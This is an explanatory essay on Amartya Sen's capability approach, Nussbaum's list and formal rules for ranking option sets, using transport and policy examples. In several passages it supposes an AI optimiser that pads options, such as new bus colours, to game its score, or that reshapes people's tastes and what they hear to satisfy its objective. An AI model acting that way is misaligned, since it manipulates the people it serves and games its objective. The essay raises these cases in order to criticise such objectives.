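# Measuring capabilities versus maximising them: the capability approach and its use as an objective for AI

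## What the capability approach evaluates, and what it leaves open

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly, read, move about, raise a child or vote. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in his 1979 Tanner Lecture, "Equality of What?", and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it. It has been most influential in development policy, where the United Nations Development Programme uses it as a broader alternative to measures such as national income per head.

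The capability approach has also attracted people who are looking for something to maximise. In January 2023, a post called "The Capability Approach" appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. A weekly digest, *EA & LW Forum Summaries (9th Jan to 15th Jan 23′)* (2023), lists it under the username ryancbriggs. The post recommended maximising capabilities, meaning the number of different combinations of doings and beings open to people, weighted by how much people value them. Part of the argument concerned a godlike AI trained to maximise one thing. If the AI maximised happiness, ryancbriggs expected everyone to end up on a drug drip or its equivalent. If it maximised value-weighted capabilities, ryancbriggs expected people to be much safer, because they could decline the options it gave them.

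After a reader objected on Twitter, ryancbriggs added a note to the post conceding that the capability approach is a claim about the right space for comparing well-being and "says nothing about whether capabilities should be maximized". The post had mixed Sen's idea with the habits of effective altruism. ryancbriggs labelled this a minor edit, which is fair for a post about development aid. The correction matters more for the argument about AI, because the whole proposal there is to maximise capabilities, and that idea does not come from Sen.

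### Two people with a bicycle

Two people each own a bicycle, but only one can ride. The other never learned, or has an impairment that rules out cycling. Sen's vocabulary gives us a way to record this difference, which a survey of possessions would miss.

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as getting to work quickly or being well nourished. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. If the rider decides to walk today, she still has the capability to get to work quickly, though not the functioning. The other owner, who has only the bicycle to rely on, has neither. Conversion factors determine how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns sorts them into three groups in *Core Ideas and the Framework*, a chapter of her book *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017). Personal factors include skill and physical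 condition, social factors include norms against women cycling, and environmental factors include the state of the roads. Many can change. A person who cannot walk is badly restricted in a town with broken pavements and stepped buses, but much less so in one with ramps, accessible transport and a right to a wheelchair.

The word "real" in that definition distinguishes a capability from a purely formal freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no means of getting there.

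Capabilities also have to be considered together. Robeyns describes a poor single parent in a society without decent social provision, who could either hold a job that feeds the family or stay at home and look after the children, but not both. A list of her separate opportunities would include both, but her capability set, meaning all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, of which she lives one, has no combination that includes both. A person's capabilities can also depend on other people's choices. Robeyns takes from the economist Kaushik Basu the point that a teenager whose family can pay for only one child's higher education has that capability only if no older sibling has already used the money.

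Robeyns warns that functionings and capabilities, as she defines them, are neutral in value, which matters directly for any plan to increase capabilities in general. Being ill is a functioning, for example, and in a country that never punishes rape, would-be rapists have a capability that nobody has reason to protect. Many writers build value into the definition by counting only what people "have reason to value". But this merges the decision to look at capabilities at all with the decision to favour some capabilities over others, and each decision needs its own defence.

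Sen gave these ideas a formal shape in 1985, which Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set out step by step. Person *i* has a bundle of goods, xᵢ. A function c turns goods into their characteristics; a bicycle, for instance, can carry one person faster than walking pace. The person then chooses a way of using those characteristics, fᵢ, from the set Fᵢ of ways open to her. What results is a list, or vector, of functionings:

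bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ))

Keep the goods fixed, let the way of using them vary, and the result is everything she could achieve with that one bundle:

Pᵢ(xᵢ) = { bᵢ | bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) for some fᵢ ∈ Fᵢ }

Usually she could have had other bundles as well. Write Xᵢ for all the bundles she can command, which Sen calls her entitlements. Her capability set is then

Qᵢ = { bᵢ | bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) for some fᵢ ∈ Fᵢ and some xᵢ ∈ Xᵢ }

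The two bicycle owners have the same x, and the same c because the characteristics belong to the bicycle. They differ in F. The rider can ride the bicycle or leave it in the shed, so her P contains a quick journey and a slow one, while the other owner can only leave it in the shed, so his P contains only the slow journey. Suppose each can now exchange the bicycle for a bus pass. The non-rider can do no more with a bicycle than before, but his X now includes the bus pass, so his Q includes the quick journey.

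Q is a set, and its definition doesn't assign it a number, rank one person's set against another's, or imply that a bigger set is better. Basu and López-Calva doubt that anyone could completely formalise the idea of capability, but they don't see this as an objection to it, since the same may be true of liberty and happiness.

### Income, happiness and satisfied preferences

Alternatives such as income are much easier to measure than capabilities, but Sen argues that, as with the bicycle, people differ in what they can do with the same income. If a disabled person and a non-disabled person receive the same amount of money, the disabled person may be worse off for two reasons: she can do less with each thing she buys, and she has less left to spend after paying for a wheelchair. Sen made the same objection to the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to compare people by their share of "primary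 goods" such as liberties, income and the social bases of self-respect. That list is far wider than income, but it still consists mostly of means.

How much this matters in practice is an empirical question. Robeyns cites Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi's analysis of a Chilean household survey, which found that income by itself was not a significant determinant of shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition. Income's role depended on other features of the person, the household and the region. The survey covered only one country in the 1990s, but Robeyns reports that many later studies also found a gap between income-based measures of poverty and measures based on how people are faring.

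Happiness fails for a different reason, which is that people adjust to what they can expect. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a 1985 passage in which Sen says that the beggar, the landless labourer, the overworked servant and the subjugated housewife tend to accept their circumstances, and that their deprivations are "suppressed and muffled in the scale of utilities". An evaluator who looked only at reported satisfaction would conclude that these people need little. Sen still counts feeling happy as a functioning like any other, but he objects to using it as the only measure.

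Adaptation affects desires as much as moods, so it also counts against satisfied preferences as a measure of well-being. The same objection applies to a footnote in the forum post, where ryancbriggs suggested working out the value of each capability set from the way people act. Coming to terms with deprivation changes how people act, so weights taken from their behaviour would bring back the distortion that Sen wanted to escape.

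People also value options they do not take. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be in the same nutritional state, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Basu and López-Calva give a milder example, of a man who stayed in Poland instead of going to Florida. Before judging how well off he is, we would want to know whether he preferred Poland, could not afford the fare or could not get a visa. They conclude that a proper assessment must consider both the options a person had and the one he chose.

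Several readers of the forum post had a ready answer to this. People like having options, so a theory of preferences already counts them. That seems right for most everyday cases, and it means that the argument from untaken options is weaker alone than in combination with adaptation. ryancbriggs replied with the example of women who are unhappy because they cannot vote. If the aim is happiness or satisfied preferences, there are two ways to succeed. One can give them the vote, or one can manage what they hear until they stop wanting it. If the aim is the capability to vote, only giving them the vote will do. For a powerful optimiser, changing what people want might well be the cheaper method, and this strikes me​as

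 a better reason for preferring capabilities than the drug drip. It still assumes that somebody has already decided that voting is among the capabilities that count.

### Space, measure, rule and procedure

Distinguishing four things clears up much of the confusion about maximising. An evaluative space is the kind of information used to compare people, such as income, happiness or capabilities. A measure turns that information into scores or rankings. A distribution rule combines several people's situations, for example by adding them up or by looking at the worst off. A decision procedure specifies who chooses and by what steps.

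Sen's central claim is about what information we need to judge how a life is going. An earlier text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* calls this the narrow use of the approach. In *Sen is not a capability theorist*, Baujard and Gilardone (2015) explain that a complete theory of the kind economists expect would also need a measurable definition of capabilities and a way to aggregate them. Utilitarianism has both parts, since it counts utility and combines it by summing. Replacing utility with capabilities changes what is counted but leaves open how to combine it.

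For example, a town might have to choose between funding a cycle path and an accessible minibus. The choice affects three residents, and the town counts how many of ten everyday destinations each resident could reach.

| | Confident cyclist | Occasional cyclist | Wheelchair user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Cycle path | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Minibus | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

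The town would build the path to get the highest total, or buy the minibus to do the best it can for the person with least. The minibus is also the better choice if the town wants to guarantee everyone three destinations. Neither project can guarantee everyone five, and each leaves exactly one person short, so counting the people below that threshold doesn't show which project is better.

The decision procedure also matters. If all three residents vote for their own gain, the path wins two to one, but a court enforcing a guarantee of three destinations would order the minibus. Everyone here accepts the same evaluative space and figures, though the figures themselves depend on the town's choice to count the clinic and the cinema as one destination each.

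The economist Carmen Herrero, whose formal work Basu and López-Calva summarise, considered a planner who divides a stock of goods and wants to follow Rawls in favouring the person with the least capability. It is often unclear who that person is, because each of two people can do things that the other cannot. Herrero therefore assumed that each person has a numerical capability index. She then applied the leximin rule, which raises the lowest score as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This gives the planner's problem a definite solution, but Herrero added both the index and the rule to the capability approach. Someone else could keep the index and maximise the sum of the scores instead.

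### Sen's open framework and Nussbaum's list

Sen has declined to make these additions himself. In an interview with Baujard, Gilardone and a colleague, he said of capability that "it's not a formula, it's pointing towards a certain space". When asked how he would make it operational, he said he already had: "I've told you what to look for." He also thumped the table and said that he was not a capability theorist.

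Sen thinks the people concerned should work out through public discussion which capabilities matter and how much, and that the French may reasonably reach a different view of state education from the Americans. He does not expect them to agree on a complete ranking, and is content with judgements that some situations are better than others. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can agree on such judgements while disagreeing about exact weights, and for many decisions that is enough. Sen also thinks that fair rules and procedures matter alongside capabilities. In 1999 he wrote against "the mechanical comfort of having just one homogenous 'good thing'", which is roughly what an optimiser needs.

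Nussbaum thought Sen's view offered too little to build a theory on, calling it "suggestive, but basically silent". Her own theory starts from human dignity and provides a list of central capabilities, which governments should write into their constitutions and guarantee to everyone up to a threshold. This settles much that Sen leaves open. Guaranteeing a minimum is still very different from maximising, because it doesn't require a government to keep expanding the options of people who are already well above the threshold.

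The main objection to a list is that it is paternalist. Baujard and Gilardone reconstruct an argument by the philosopher Ian Carter in which a policy maker decides that having a job belongs on the list and caring for one's sick mother does not. Policy then makes jobs easier to get and care harder to give, so a citizen who would have chosen care is steered towards work by someone else's judgement. Sen's defence is that citizens should help draw up whatever standard the government applies to their lives. This does not completely remove the difficulty, because the argument from adaptation relied on an observer being able to recognise that a contented person is deprived, and people who have adapted to their circumstances may fail to recognise this in public discussion. Nussbaum's list is less vulnerable to that problem but more open to Carter's objection.

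Baujard and Gilardone go further, arguing that capability was only ever a device in Sen's case against utility, and that a public discussion which settled on another standard would suit his idea of justice just as well. They can point to the 1979 lecture, where Sen says that his criticism of the rival views does not depend on accepting his own proposal. But he did make the proposal, and in 2009 he still described the capability approach as giving "a central role" to what people are actually able to do. The milder reading, that capability is central but not sufficient, fits both texts. Sen did not supply a quantity to be maximised on either reading.

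Robeyns makes a useful distinction when she writes that "there is one capability approach" and many capability theories. The approach is a general framework with a small compulsory core: the concepts of functioning and capability, attention to conversion factors, a plurality of values, and the principle that each person is an end. A capability theory adds to this core what a particular use requires, such as a purpose, a selection of capabilities, and perhaps weights or further moral principles. Nussbaum's theory of justice and an index of poverty are both examples. On this view, it is a mistake to criticise Sen for not providing a list of capabilities, because only particular theories need one.

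By the same reasoning, the forum post was not wrong to propose maximising value-weighted capabilities. It proposed a capability theory that adds a way to count combinations, weights inferred from behaviour, a rule for summing across people, and an AI to carry it out. Sen's arguments against using income or happiness as the measure support evaluating capabilities instead, but they don't support these additions. One reader of the post noticed that maximising the total would allow discrimination whenever the people who discriminate gain more capabilities than their victims lose.

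## Comparing sets of options

Sen defined capability sets but not how to measure their size, so anyone who wants to enlarge one must first decide when one set of options is larger or better than another. This is easy when a person gains options and loses none. But most changes add some options and remove others, and then the answer depends on the rule used to compare sets. Economists have developed several rules, which can rank even very small sets differently.

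Suppose Nora lives in a village, works in the nearest town and owns a bicycle, but has no safe way of getting to work. The county can afford one of three schemes. It can run three buses past her door at the same time each morning, identical except that one is red, one blue and one yellow. It can open a station served by a fast train. Or it can run only the red bus and build a cycle path. In this example, each way of travelling represents the combination of functionings that goes with it, so each scheme gives Nora a small capability set.

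### Counting the options

The simplest rule is to count. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that three reasonable-looking conditions leave no other rule. Write A R B for "set A offers at least as much freedom as set B", A P B for "A offers strictly more" and A I B for "they offer the same". The conditions are:

- If there is only one option, it makes no difference to freedom which option it is: {x} I {y}.
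- Two options are better than one: {x, y} P {x}, where x and y are different.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. If x is in neither A nor B, then A R B if and only if A ∪ {x} R B ∪ {x}.

Pattanaik and Xu also assume that every set offers at least as much freedom as itself, and that R is transitive, so that A R B and B R C together imply A R C. With |A| for the number of options in A, it follows that

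A R B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

The argument starts with {red bus} and {train}, which tie under the first condition. By the third condition, they still tie after the bicycle is added to both, so {red bus, bicycle} ties with {train, bicycle}. {Bicycle} also ties with {blue bus}, so adding the train to both gives a tie between {train, bicycle} and {train, blue bus}. Together, these ties imply that {red bus, bicycle} ties with {train, blue bus}, though the two sets have no option in common. Repeating the argument shows that any two sets of equal size tie. The second condition ranks {x, y} above {x}. Adding the same further options to both shows that removing an option from a set always lowers its rank, so larger sets rank above smaller ones.

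The ranking compares every pair of sets, even though Pattanaik and Xu did not have to assume that every pair is comparable. This is convenient for anyone who wants a score to maximise. The base-2 logarithm of the count gives the same ranking in bits. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle".

Counting ranks the set of three buses first, the bus and bicycle second and the train alone last. But if Nora already has the red bus, the blue one adds hardly anything. The third condition causes this problem. The blue bus and the train tie when each is the only option, so the condition requires them to tie after the red bus is added to each, although the red bus surely adds more to a train than to another bus. An optimiser with this objective would paint buses in new colours, because that is the cheapest way to create more options.

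Sen objected to the first condition in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), his reply to Pattanaik and Xu in the same volume of the journal. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a version of Sen's example, in which one set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option and the other contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting makes these sets equal, but three options that a person would hate give her less freedom than three that she would love. Counting can also miss an improvement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sen's view that eradicating malaria from an area increases its residents' capability, although it adds no options. If anything, it removes one, since they can no longer choose to live with malaria.

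Foster shows that the condition Sen rejected has strong consequences even when the other two are weakened. In his version, an extra option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, and adding the same option to two sets need only preserve a ranking that already holds. The only rules that satisfy all three conditions are counting options, counting them up to some cap, and treating all sets as equal. Foster reads the theorem as a result about ignorance, because if we can't tell good options from bad ones, we can do little except count them. Usually we know much more than that about the options.

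An obvious fix is to weight each option by its value, which is one way of reading the proposal in ryancbriggs's forum post. Suppose that Nora is in a hurry, and values the train at 10, any bus at 7 and the bicycle at 2. The three buses together now score 21, the train alone 10, and the bus and bicycle together 9. The weights deal with bad options but make the problem of duplicates worse, because each copy of a fairly good bus adds another 7 points. An optimiser would still paint buses to create more options, and would now choose good buses to paint.

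Sen himself suggested a more cautious rule in 1991, which Foster also sets out. Set A ranks at least as high as set B if one can pair each option in B with a different option in A that is at least as good. This rule ranks three wonderful options above three dismal ones, but it leaves some pairs of sets unranked. Foster puts the share at about 15 per cent when there are five options in strict order of preference. When Nora is in a hurry, the rule still ranks three identical buses above a bus and a bicycle.

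### Valuing a set by its best option

An economist would probably have started somewhere else. Nora will take only one form of transport to work, so a set is worth as much to her as the best thing in it. Economists call this the indirect utility of the set:

U(A) = the highest u(a) among the options a in A

Here u(a) is the value that Nora places on option a. The train now has the highest score, 10, and the other two schemes tie at 7. Adding duplicates or bad options to a set does not raise its score. The rule also satisfies a condition that counting violates: if A is at least as good as B and at least as good as D, then A is at least as good as B and D together.

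The value of a set of options depends on who chooses from it. Foster points out that if a mortal enemy were to choose, the set would be worth only as much as its worst option, and adding an option could never raise its value. The best-option rule assumes that Nora knows what she wants and gets to pick it.

An optimiser following the best-option rule would provide one excellent option and nothing else. Once the train is running, neither spending money on the cycle path nor closing it would change the score. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under the rule, she is equally free whether her society allows her only that career or lets her choose it from a wide range.

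Foster describes a rule, studied by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, that compares sets by their best options and uses the number of options to break ties. An optimiser following this rule would build the train first, then paint carriages to increase the number of options.

### Keeping options open

Jill might not know yet whether she will prefer engineering or teaching. If so, the option she doesn't choose was still useful to have, because she might have wanted it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this idea into a theory of how people rank sets of options.

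Kreps considered a person who picks a set now and will pick one thing from it later. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and he allowed two sets together to be strictly better than either alone, which the best-option rule never does. His further condition was that if adding B to A brings no gain, then adding B to a larger set that contains A brings none either. A person who ranks sets in this way acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. There is some list of possible tastes s, each with its own utility function uₛ, such that she ranks sets by

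V(A) = Σₛ (the highest uₛ(a) among the options a in A)

This measure adds up the value of the best option for each possible taste. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a similar measure of freedom in 1995, with an explicit probability for each taste.

Suppose Nora is in a hurry on half of all mornings, with the values given above, and wants exercise on the other half, when the bicycle is worth 10 to her and a bus or train only 2. The expected value of the three buses is (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. The train scores (10 + 2)/2 = 6, and the bus with the bicycle scores (7 + 10)/2 = 8.5. This is the first rule that ranks the bus and bicycle highest. The blue and yellow buses add nothing to the score because they are never better than the red one.

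An optimiser would supply something good for each taste it expected and nothing for tastes it thought impossible. If it could also influence Nora's tastes, it could do better still by making sure she is always in a hurry, which would let it build only the train and score 10. The formula does not penalise this, because it takes the list of tastes as an input.

It would also be hard to infer that list from Nora's choices, because different lists can generate the same ranking in Kreps's model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) removed this ambiguity in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* by letting people rank a richer class of sets, whose members are lotteries. However, few people have ever reported such rankings to a planner or anyone else.

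Flexibility also has value only if Nora learns what she wants before she has to choose. Suppose the county makes everyone commit in January to one form of transport for the year. Her best choice between the bus and the bicycle is then the bicycle, which averages 6, the same as the train. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) studies people who still cannot compare their options when they have to choose, and who may therefore prefer a smaller set.

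### Tastes a reasonable person might have

Nora's own expectations about what she will want may be too narrow a basis for comparing sets of options. Someone who has never seen a woman become an engineer may assign no probability to wanting to be one. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed using the preferences that a reasonable person in Nora's position might have instead. Foster's version, which he calls effective freedom, ranks set A at least as high as set B if A's best option is at least as good as B's according to every one of these preferences.

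The rule does not need probabilities. With Nora's hurried mornings listed first and her active mornings second, the three buses score (7, 2), the train (10, 2) and the bus with the bicycle (7, 10). The train and the bus with the bicycle both beat the three buses, but the rule does not rank them against each other, because the train is better on hurried mornings and the bus with the bicycle is better on active ones. Both are maximal, since no scheme beats either, but neither is optimal.

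This method can rank sets even when the preferences rank every pair of options in opposite ways. Foster imagines Kamala, a film enthusiast who on some nights wants dancing without fights and on others wants fights without dancing. She ranks four films in one order in the first mood and in the reverse order in the second. In either mood, she prefers a choice between the best dance film and the best fight film to a choice between the two films ranked in the middle.

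An optimiser may need a complete ranking, however, and Arrow thought that any useful concept of freedom "must lead to a complete ordering". Foster offers one way to produce one. For each set A, he counts every option in the world that A makes redundant, meaning that whichever preference turns out to be the real one, A contains something at least as good. Among the five ways of travelling in Nora's example, the train makes four redundant (itself and the buses), and the bus with the bicycle also makes four redundant (the buses and the bicycle), so they tie. Now suppose that somebody invents a slower train, worth 8 when Nora is in a hurry and 2 when she wants exercise, which none of the schemes would provide. The fast train makes it redundant, but the bus and bicycle do not, so the train now ranks higher, by five to four. A near-duplicate has again changed the ranking, even though Nora doesn't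 have it as an option.

The result also depends on which preferences count as reasonable. The rule excludes trivial options only because someone has already left trivial preferences off the list. If the list included someone who cares intensely about the colour of buses, the blue bus would add to freedom.

### Rewarding variety

If the problem is that the buses are alike, one could measure how different the options are. The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe did this in 2002 by listing attributes that options may have and giving each a weight. They defined the diversity of a set as the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has, so a second option with the same attributes adds no diversity.

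Give public transport a weight of 4, travelling under one's own power 4, and each colour of bus 0.1. The three buses score 4.3, the train 4 and the bus with the bicycle 8.1. Here are all of Nora's results:

| Rule | Three buses | Train | Bus and bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of values, in a hurry | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| Best option, in a hurry | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Expected best option | 4.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
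| Best option for each taste | (7, 2) | (10, 2) | (7, 10) |
| Diversity | 4.3 | 4 | 8.1 |

The diversity measure favours the bus and bicycle, but it also ranks the three buses slightly above a train that is at least as good on any morning, because its list of attributes includes colour but not speed. Even the small weight on colour would be a problem if an optimiser maximised this measure, since forty-two buses in different colours would score 8.2 and beat the bus and bicycle. Setting that weight to zero would prevent this, but if the list included water and animal transport, the optimiser might then add a canoe and a mule, which would raise the score without necessarily making it easier to get to work.

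The formula is also closer to Kreps's than it looks. If we treat each attribute as a possible taste, which options with the attribute satisfy completely and other options do not satisfy at all, then finding the best option for each taste and adding up the weights of the tastes that are satisfied gives exactly the diversity score. Measuring diversity is therefore still a way of valuing options, based on a list of attributes that someone has to write.

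### Between counting and preferences

Each of these rules faces a problem over where its values come from. If the score contains no judgement about what options are worth, a new colour of bus adds as much as the vote, and an optimiser will add whatever kind of option is easiest to produce. Using the person's own preferences solves the problem of trivial options but removes much of the reason for talking about capabilities. Under the best-option rule, the value of Nora's set is just the value she places on the option she will choose, so maximising it means maximising the satisfaction of her preferences.

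Kreps's rule does better because it protects options that a person may come to want, which matters for Jill, who knows she is undecided. But it helps less with adaptation. If a woman has accepted having no vote and expects never to want one, neither the best-option rule nor Kreps's counts getting the vote as a gain for her.

Foster's results suggest that this problem does not come from a poor choice of formula. When only one preference is possible, effective freedom becomes the best-option rule. When every ordering of the options is possible, effective freedom can rank one set above another only if the first contains everything in the second. Completing this ranking by Foster's method gives the counting rule. Arrow's measure also gives the counting rule if all orderings are equally likely and the utility of an option is the number of options it equals or beats. Counting and preference satisfaction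 are therefore the two ends of a scale that runs from knowing nothing about what the person might want to knowing exactly what they want. A measure between them has to rely on a judgement about which wants to take seriously.

### Fasting and starving

Sen's best-known argument that unchosen options matter is the contrast between fasting and starving. In a 1987 lecture, *Freedom of Choice*, he suggested recording the difference either by treating choosing as a valuable functioning in itself or by including the available options in the description of what a person does. In the second approach, x/S means doing x when the options were S. If someone empties the kitchen of a woman who is fasting, S shrinks to T and x/S becomes x/T. She goes without food in both cases, but she is fasting only in the first.

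This directly challenges the best-option rule, under which removing an option that nobody would have chosen makes the set no worse. Sen adds that he might choose The Times over every other paper, yet pick another if the government insisted that people read only The Times. A reader who objects to censorship has good reason to violate economists' common assumption that someone who picks x from a large set will also pick x from any smaller set that contains it.

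This seems to me a strong argument that unchosen options can matter, but it does less to solve the problem of weights. Fasting depends on having food available but not on having a tenth brand of washing powder, and Sen's notation does not show which rejected options make a difference. If the person's own preferences determine this, a defender of preference satisfaction can accept the whole example. On that account, the person prefers fasting to eating, dislikes going hungry when there is no food, and therefore wants the kitchen full. Sen describes the case partly in terms of what the person prefers.

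The notation also makes it much harder to infer what options are worth from how people behave, which was the aim of the forum post. If x/S and x/T are different things, a person can choose one and then not the other without being inconsistent, and Sen accepts that the usual test of consistency then "demands nothing at all".

Valuing choice for its own sake avoids the collapse more cleanly. Sen separates how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom matters to her well-being, so losing an unused cycle path can reduce Nora's freedom without harming her. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, builds a measure along these lines, with an instrumental part based on preferences and an intrinsic part that extends Nehring and Puppe's measure of diversity. But a planner who must choose between the train and the cycle path still needs to know how much intrinsic freedom is worth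 a faster journey. Giving the intrinsic part very little weight favours the train and makes the measure depend almost entirely on preferences, while giving it a great deal makes options like the canoe and the mule count heavily again.

Sen can also escape the dilemma by taking the weights from what people have reason to value. The vote then counts even for someone who has stopped wanting it, and the tenth brand of washing powder counts for little. That last judgement is provisional, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a choice between two washing liquids would become relevant to health if one of them turned out to affect it. Weighting options this way is the most convincing reply to the dilemma for the serious deprivations Sen had in mind, but it relies on a judgement about value from outside the set.

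The economist Robert Sugden objects to that judgement. If freedom consists of capabilities that people have reason to value, someone has to decide which reasons are good, and it may not be the person whose freedom is at stake. Suppose people conclude, after public discussion, that Nora has no reason to value a faster journey. Losing the train would then not count as a loss of freedom, however much she wanted to catch it. The objection is stronger for trains and careers than for being well nourished, since few people want to be unable to eat properly.

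Sugden shares Sen's interest in opportunity. In *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998), he distinguishes between judging social arrangements by the opportunities open to each person and the older practice of judging them by how far they satisfy preferences. His criterion in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* is that a person should be able "to satisfy whatever preferences he then wants to act on". Those preferences need not be coherent or predictable, and a person can regard future preferences as their own without knowing what they will be.

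On this view, having more opportunity is in Nora's interest whatever she wants, and nobody has to approve her reasons. The view also removes the incentive for padding, provided that "more" means keeping every existing option and adding to them. Adding a blue bus may then be a small gain, but no number of blue buses can make up for closing the cycle path. However, the criterion ranks very few sets. None of the county's three schemes contains all the options in another, so the criterion gives no reason to choose one over the others. Sugden himself concluded in 2003 that opportunity in this sense is impossible to measure.

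## Combining many capabilities into one score

Nora's county was only choosing how she would get to work. Most public decisions affect several parts of people's lives, and money spent on clinics can't be spent on schools. Anyone who wants a single score must decide which capabilities to include and how much of one makes up for a loss of another.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum has made the first of these decisions openly. The list that she derives from human dignity has ten central capabilities:

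- Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
- Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
- Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choice in sex and reproduction.
- Senses, imagination and thought: using them in a way that education has informed, with freedom of expression and religion.
- Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear blighting one's emotional development.
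- Practical reason: forming an idea of the good and reflecting critically on how to live.
- Affiliation: living with others and showing concern for them, and having the standing of an equal.
- Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
- Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
- Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms.

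Nussbaum deliberately gives no weights to the capabilities on her list. She thinks a society that neglects one capability to promote the others has failed its citizens, however well it does on the rest. Her list specifies which capabilities count, but anyone who wants to combine them into one score has to choose the weights themselves.

She also has a good argument that somebody must choose which freedoms to protect, because freedoms conflict and a government cannot simply promote freedom in general. Rich people's freedom to fund election campaigns reduces the influence of a poor person's vote, and firms' freedom to pollute reduces everyone else's freedom to enjoy clean air. A government that wants to protect the vote and the air has to decide that some freedoms matter more than others, and that some do not deserve protection at all.

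### Sen's refusal of a fixed list

Sen has often named capabilities that he thinks important, such as being well nourished, moving about and taking part in public life. But in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), he rejects a complete and permanent list that theorists draw up without public discussion. Leaving a capability off such a list gives it a weight of zero for every purpose and in all social conditions.

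He gives three reasons for thinking this dogmatic. First, a measure of extreme poverty and a statement of human rights need different lists. Second, conditions change. In 1947 it was reasonable for newly independent India to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but internet access has since become an important capability for Indians. Third, people learn from argument. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedoms that earlier writers had barely recognised, such as freedom from fixed family roles.

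Ranking the capabilities in strict order would avoid the need for weights, but if nutrition always came ahead of shelter, the smallest improvement in nutrition would outweigh any loss of shelter. Fixed weights have a similar problem because they don't change with people's circumstances. Sen thinks that nutrition should come first when people are dying of hunger, and that shelter may deserve more weight when most people are well fed but lack protection from the weather.

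The disagreement with Nussbaum is narrower than it first appears, because she treats her list as open to revision and words it abstractly so that each country can fill in the details. Only particular capability theories need a list, so the serious question is how to choose one. Nussbaum relies on philosophical argument and Sen on public reasoning. Robeyns reports in *Critiques and Debates*, another chapter of her book, that others have proposed starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

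The zero weight on unlisted capabilities is the most worrying part of Sen's argument when applied to an optimiser. People who use an incomplete list to compare countries can notice that something is missing and say so. An optimiser with the same list as its objective would give up any amount of an unlisted capability for a tiny gain in a listed one. If its designers had copied India's priorities from 1947, it would have had reason to preserve the internet only where it helped with schooling or health.

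### Whether a list is paternalist

Carter's example, in which policy steers a citizen away from caring for his mother, showed how a list can favour some lives over others. The usual reply is that governments should secure capabilities and let individuals choose their functionings. The American Amish, for instance, believe taking part in politics is wrong, but they can support everyone's right to vote because nobody makes them use it.

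That reply deals with compulsion, but not with who chose to put voting on the list. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, quotes Carter's point that identifying specific capabilities still requires a list of "independently specified functionings". She also notes that Nussbaum sometimes goes further than offering opportunities. Nussbaum thinks governments may sometimes promote health itself, and may stop adults from permanently signing away a major capability, for example by selling themselves into slavery.

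The philosopher Richard Arneson asks, in effect, why Nussbaum should be content with the mere opportunity for functionings if she knows which ones make a life go well. Nussbaum answers that politics should not endorse any one complete view of what is valuable in life. She asks citizens to accept her list for political purposes only, whatever their religion or philosophy.

Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, sees a tension behind both objections. Capability theorists focus on opportunities to avoid paternalism, but are drawn back to what people do with those opportunities because they don't want to fetishise them. He argues that they can avoid paternalism entirely only by recognising that freedom has some value regardless of what it is the freedom to do. Pellegrino, in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, argues that freedom is a condition for valuable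 actions to have their value, but has no independent value.

Carter's proposal would be a poor basis for a score on its own because, like counting options, it could not rank the vote above a blue bus. Begon suggests a compromise in which people are entitled to control over central areas of their lives, and no single functioning is treated as the valuable one. This accommodates people who cannot or do not want to perform a standard functioning. Someone still has to decide which areas are central, so the compromise still needs a list, though a less intrusive one.

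### Three policies and two averages

Suppose the county has settled on two dimensions, health and education, and scores each from 0 to 10. It has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Health | Education | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B scores higher than C on both health and education, so anyone who cares about both can rank B above C without deciding how much each matters. A scores higher than B and C on health but lower than both on education. The scores therefore give only a partial ordering, with B above C and A unranked against either.

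Averaging the health and education scores makes it possible to compare any two policies. The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the two scores, and it puts A ahead of B. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, and √(8 × 3) is about 4.9, so B comes out ahead. Both rules give health and education equal weight, yet they rank the policies differently.

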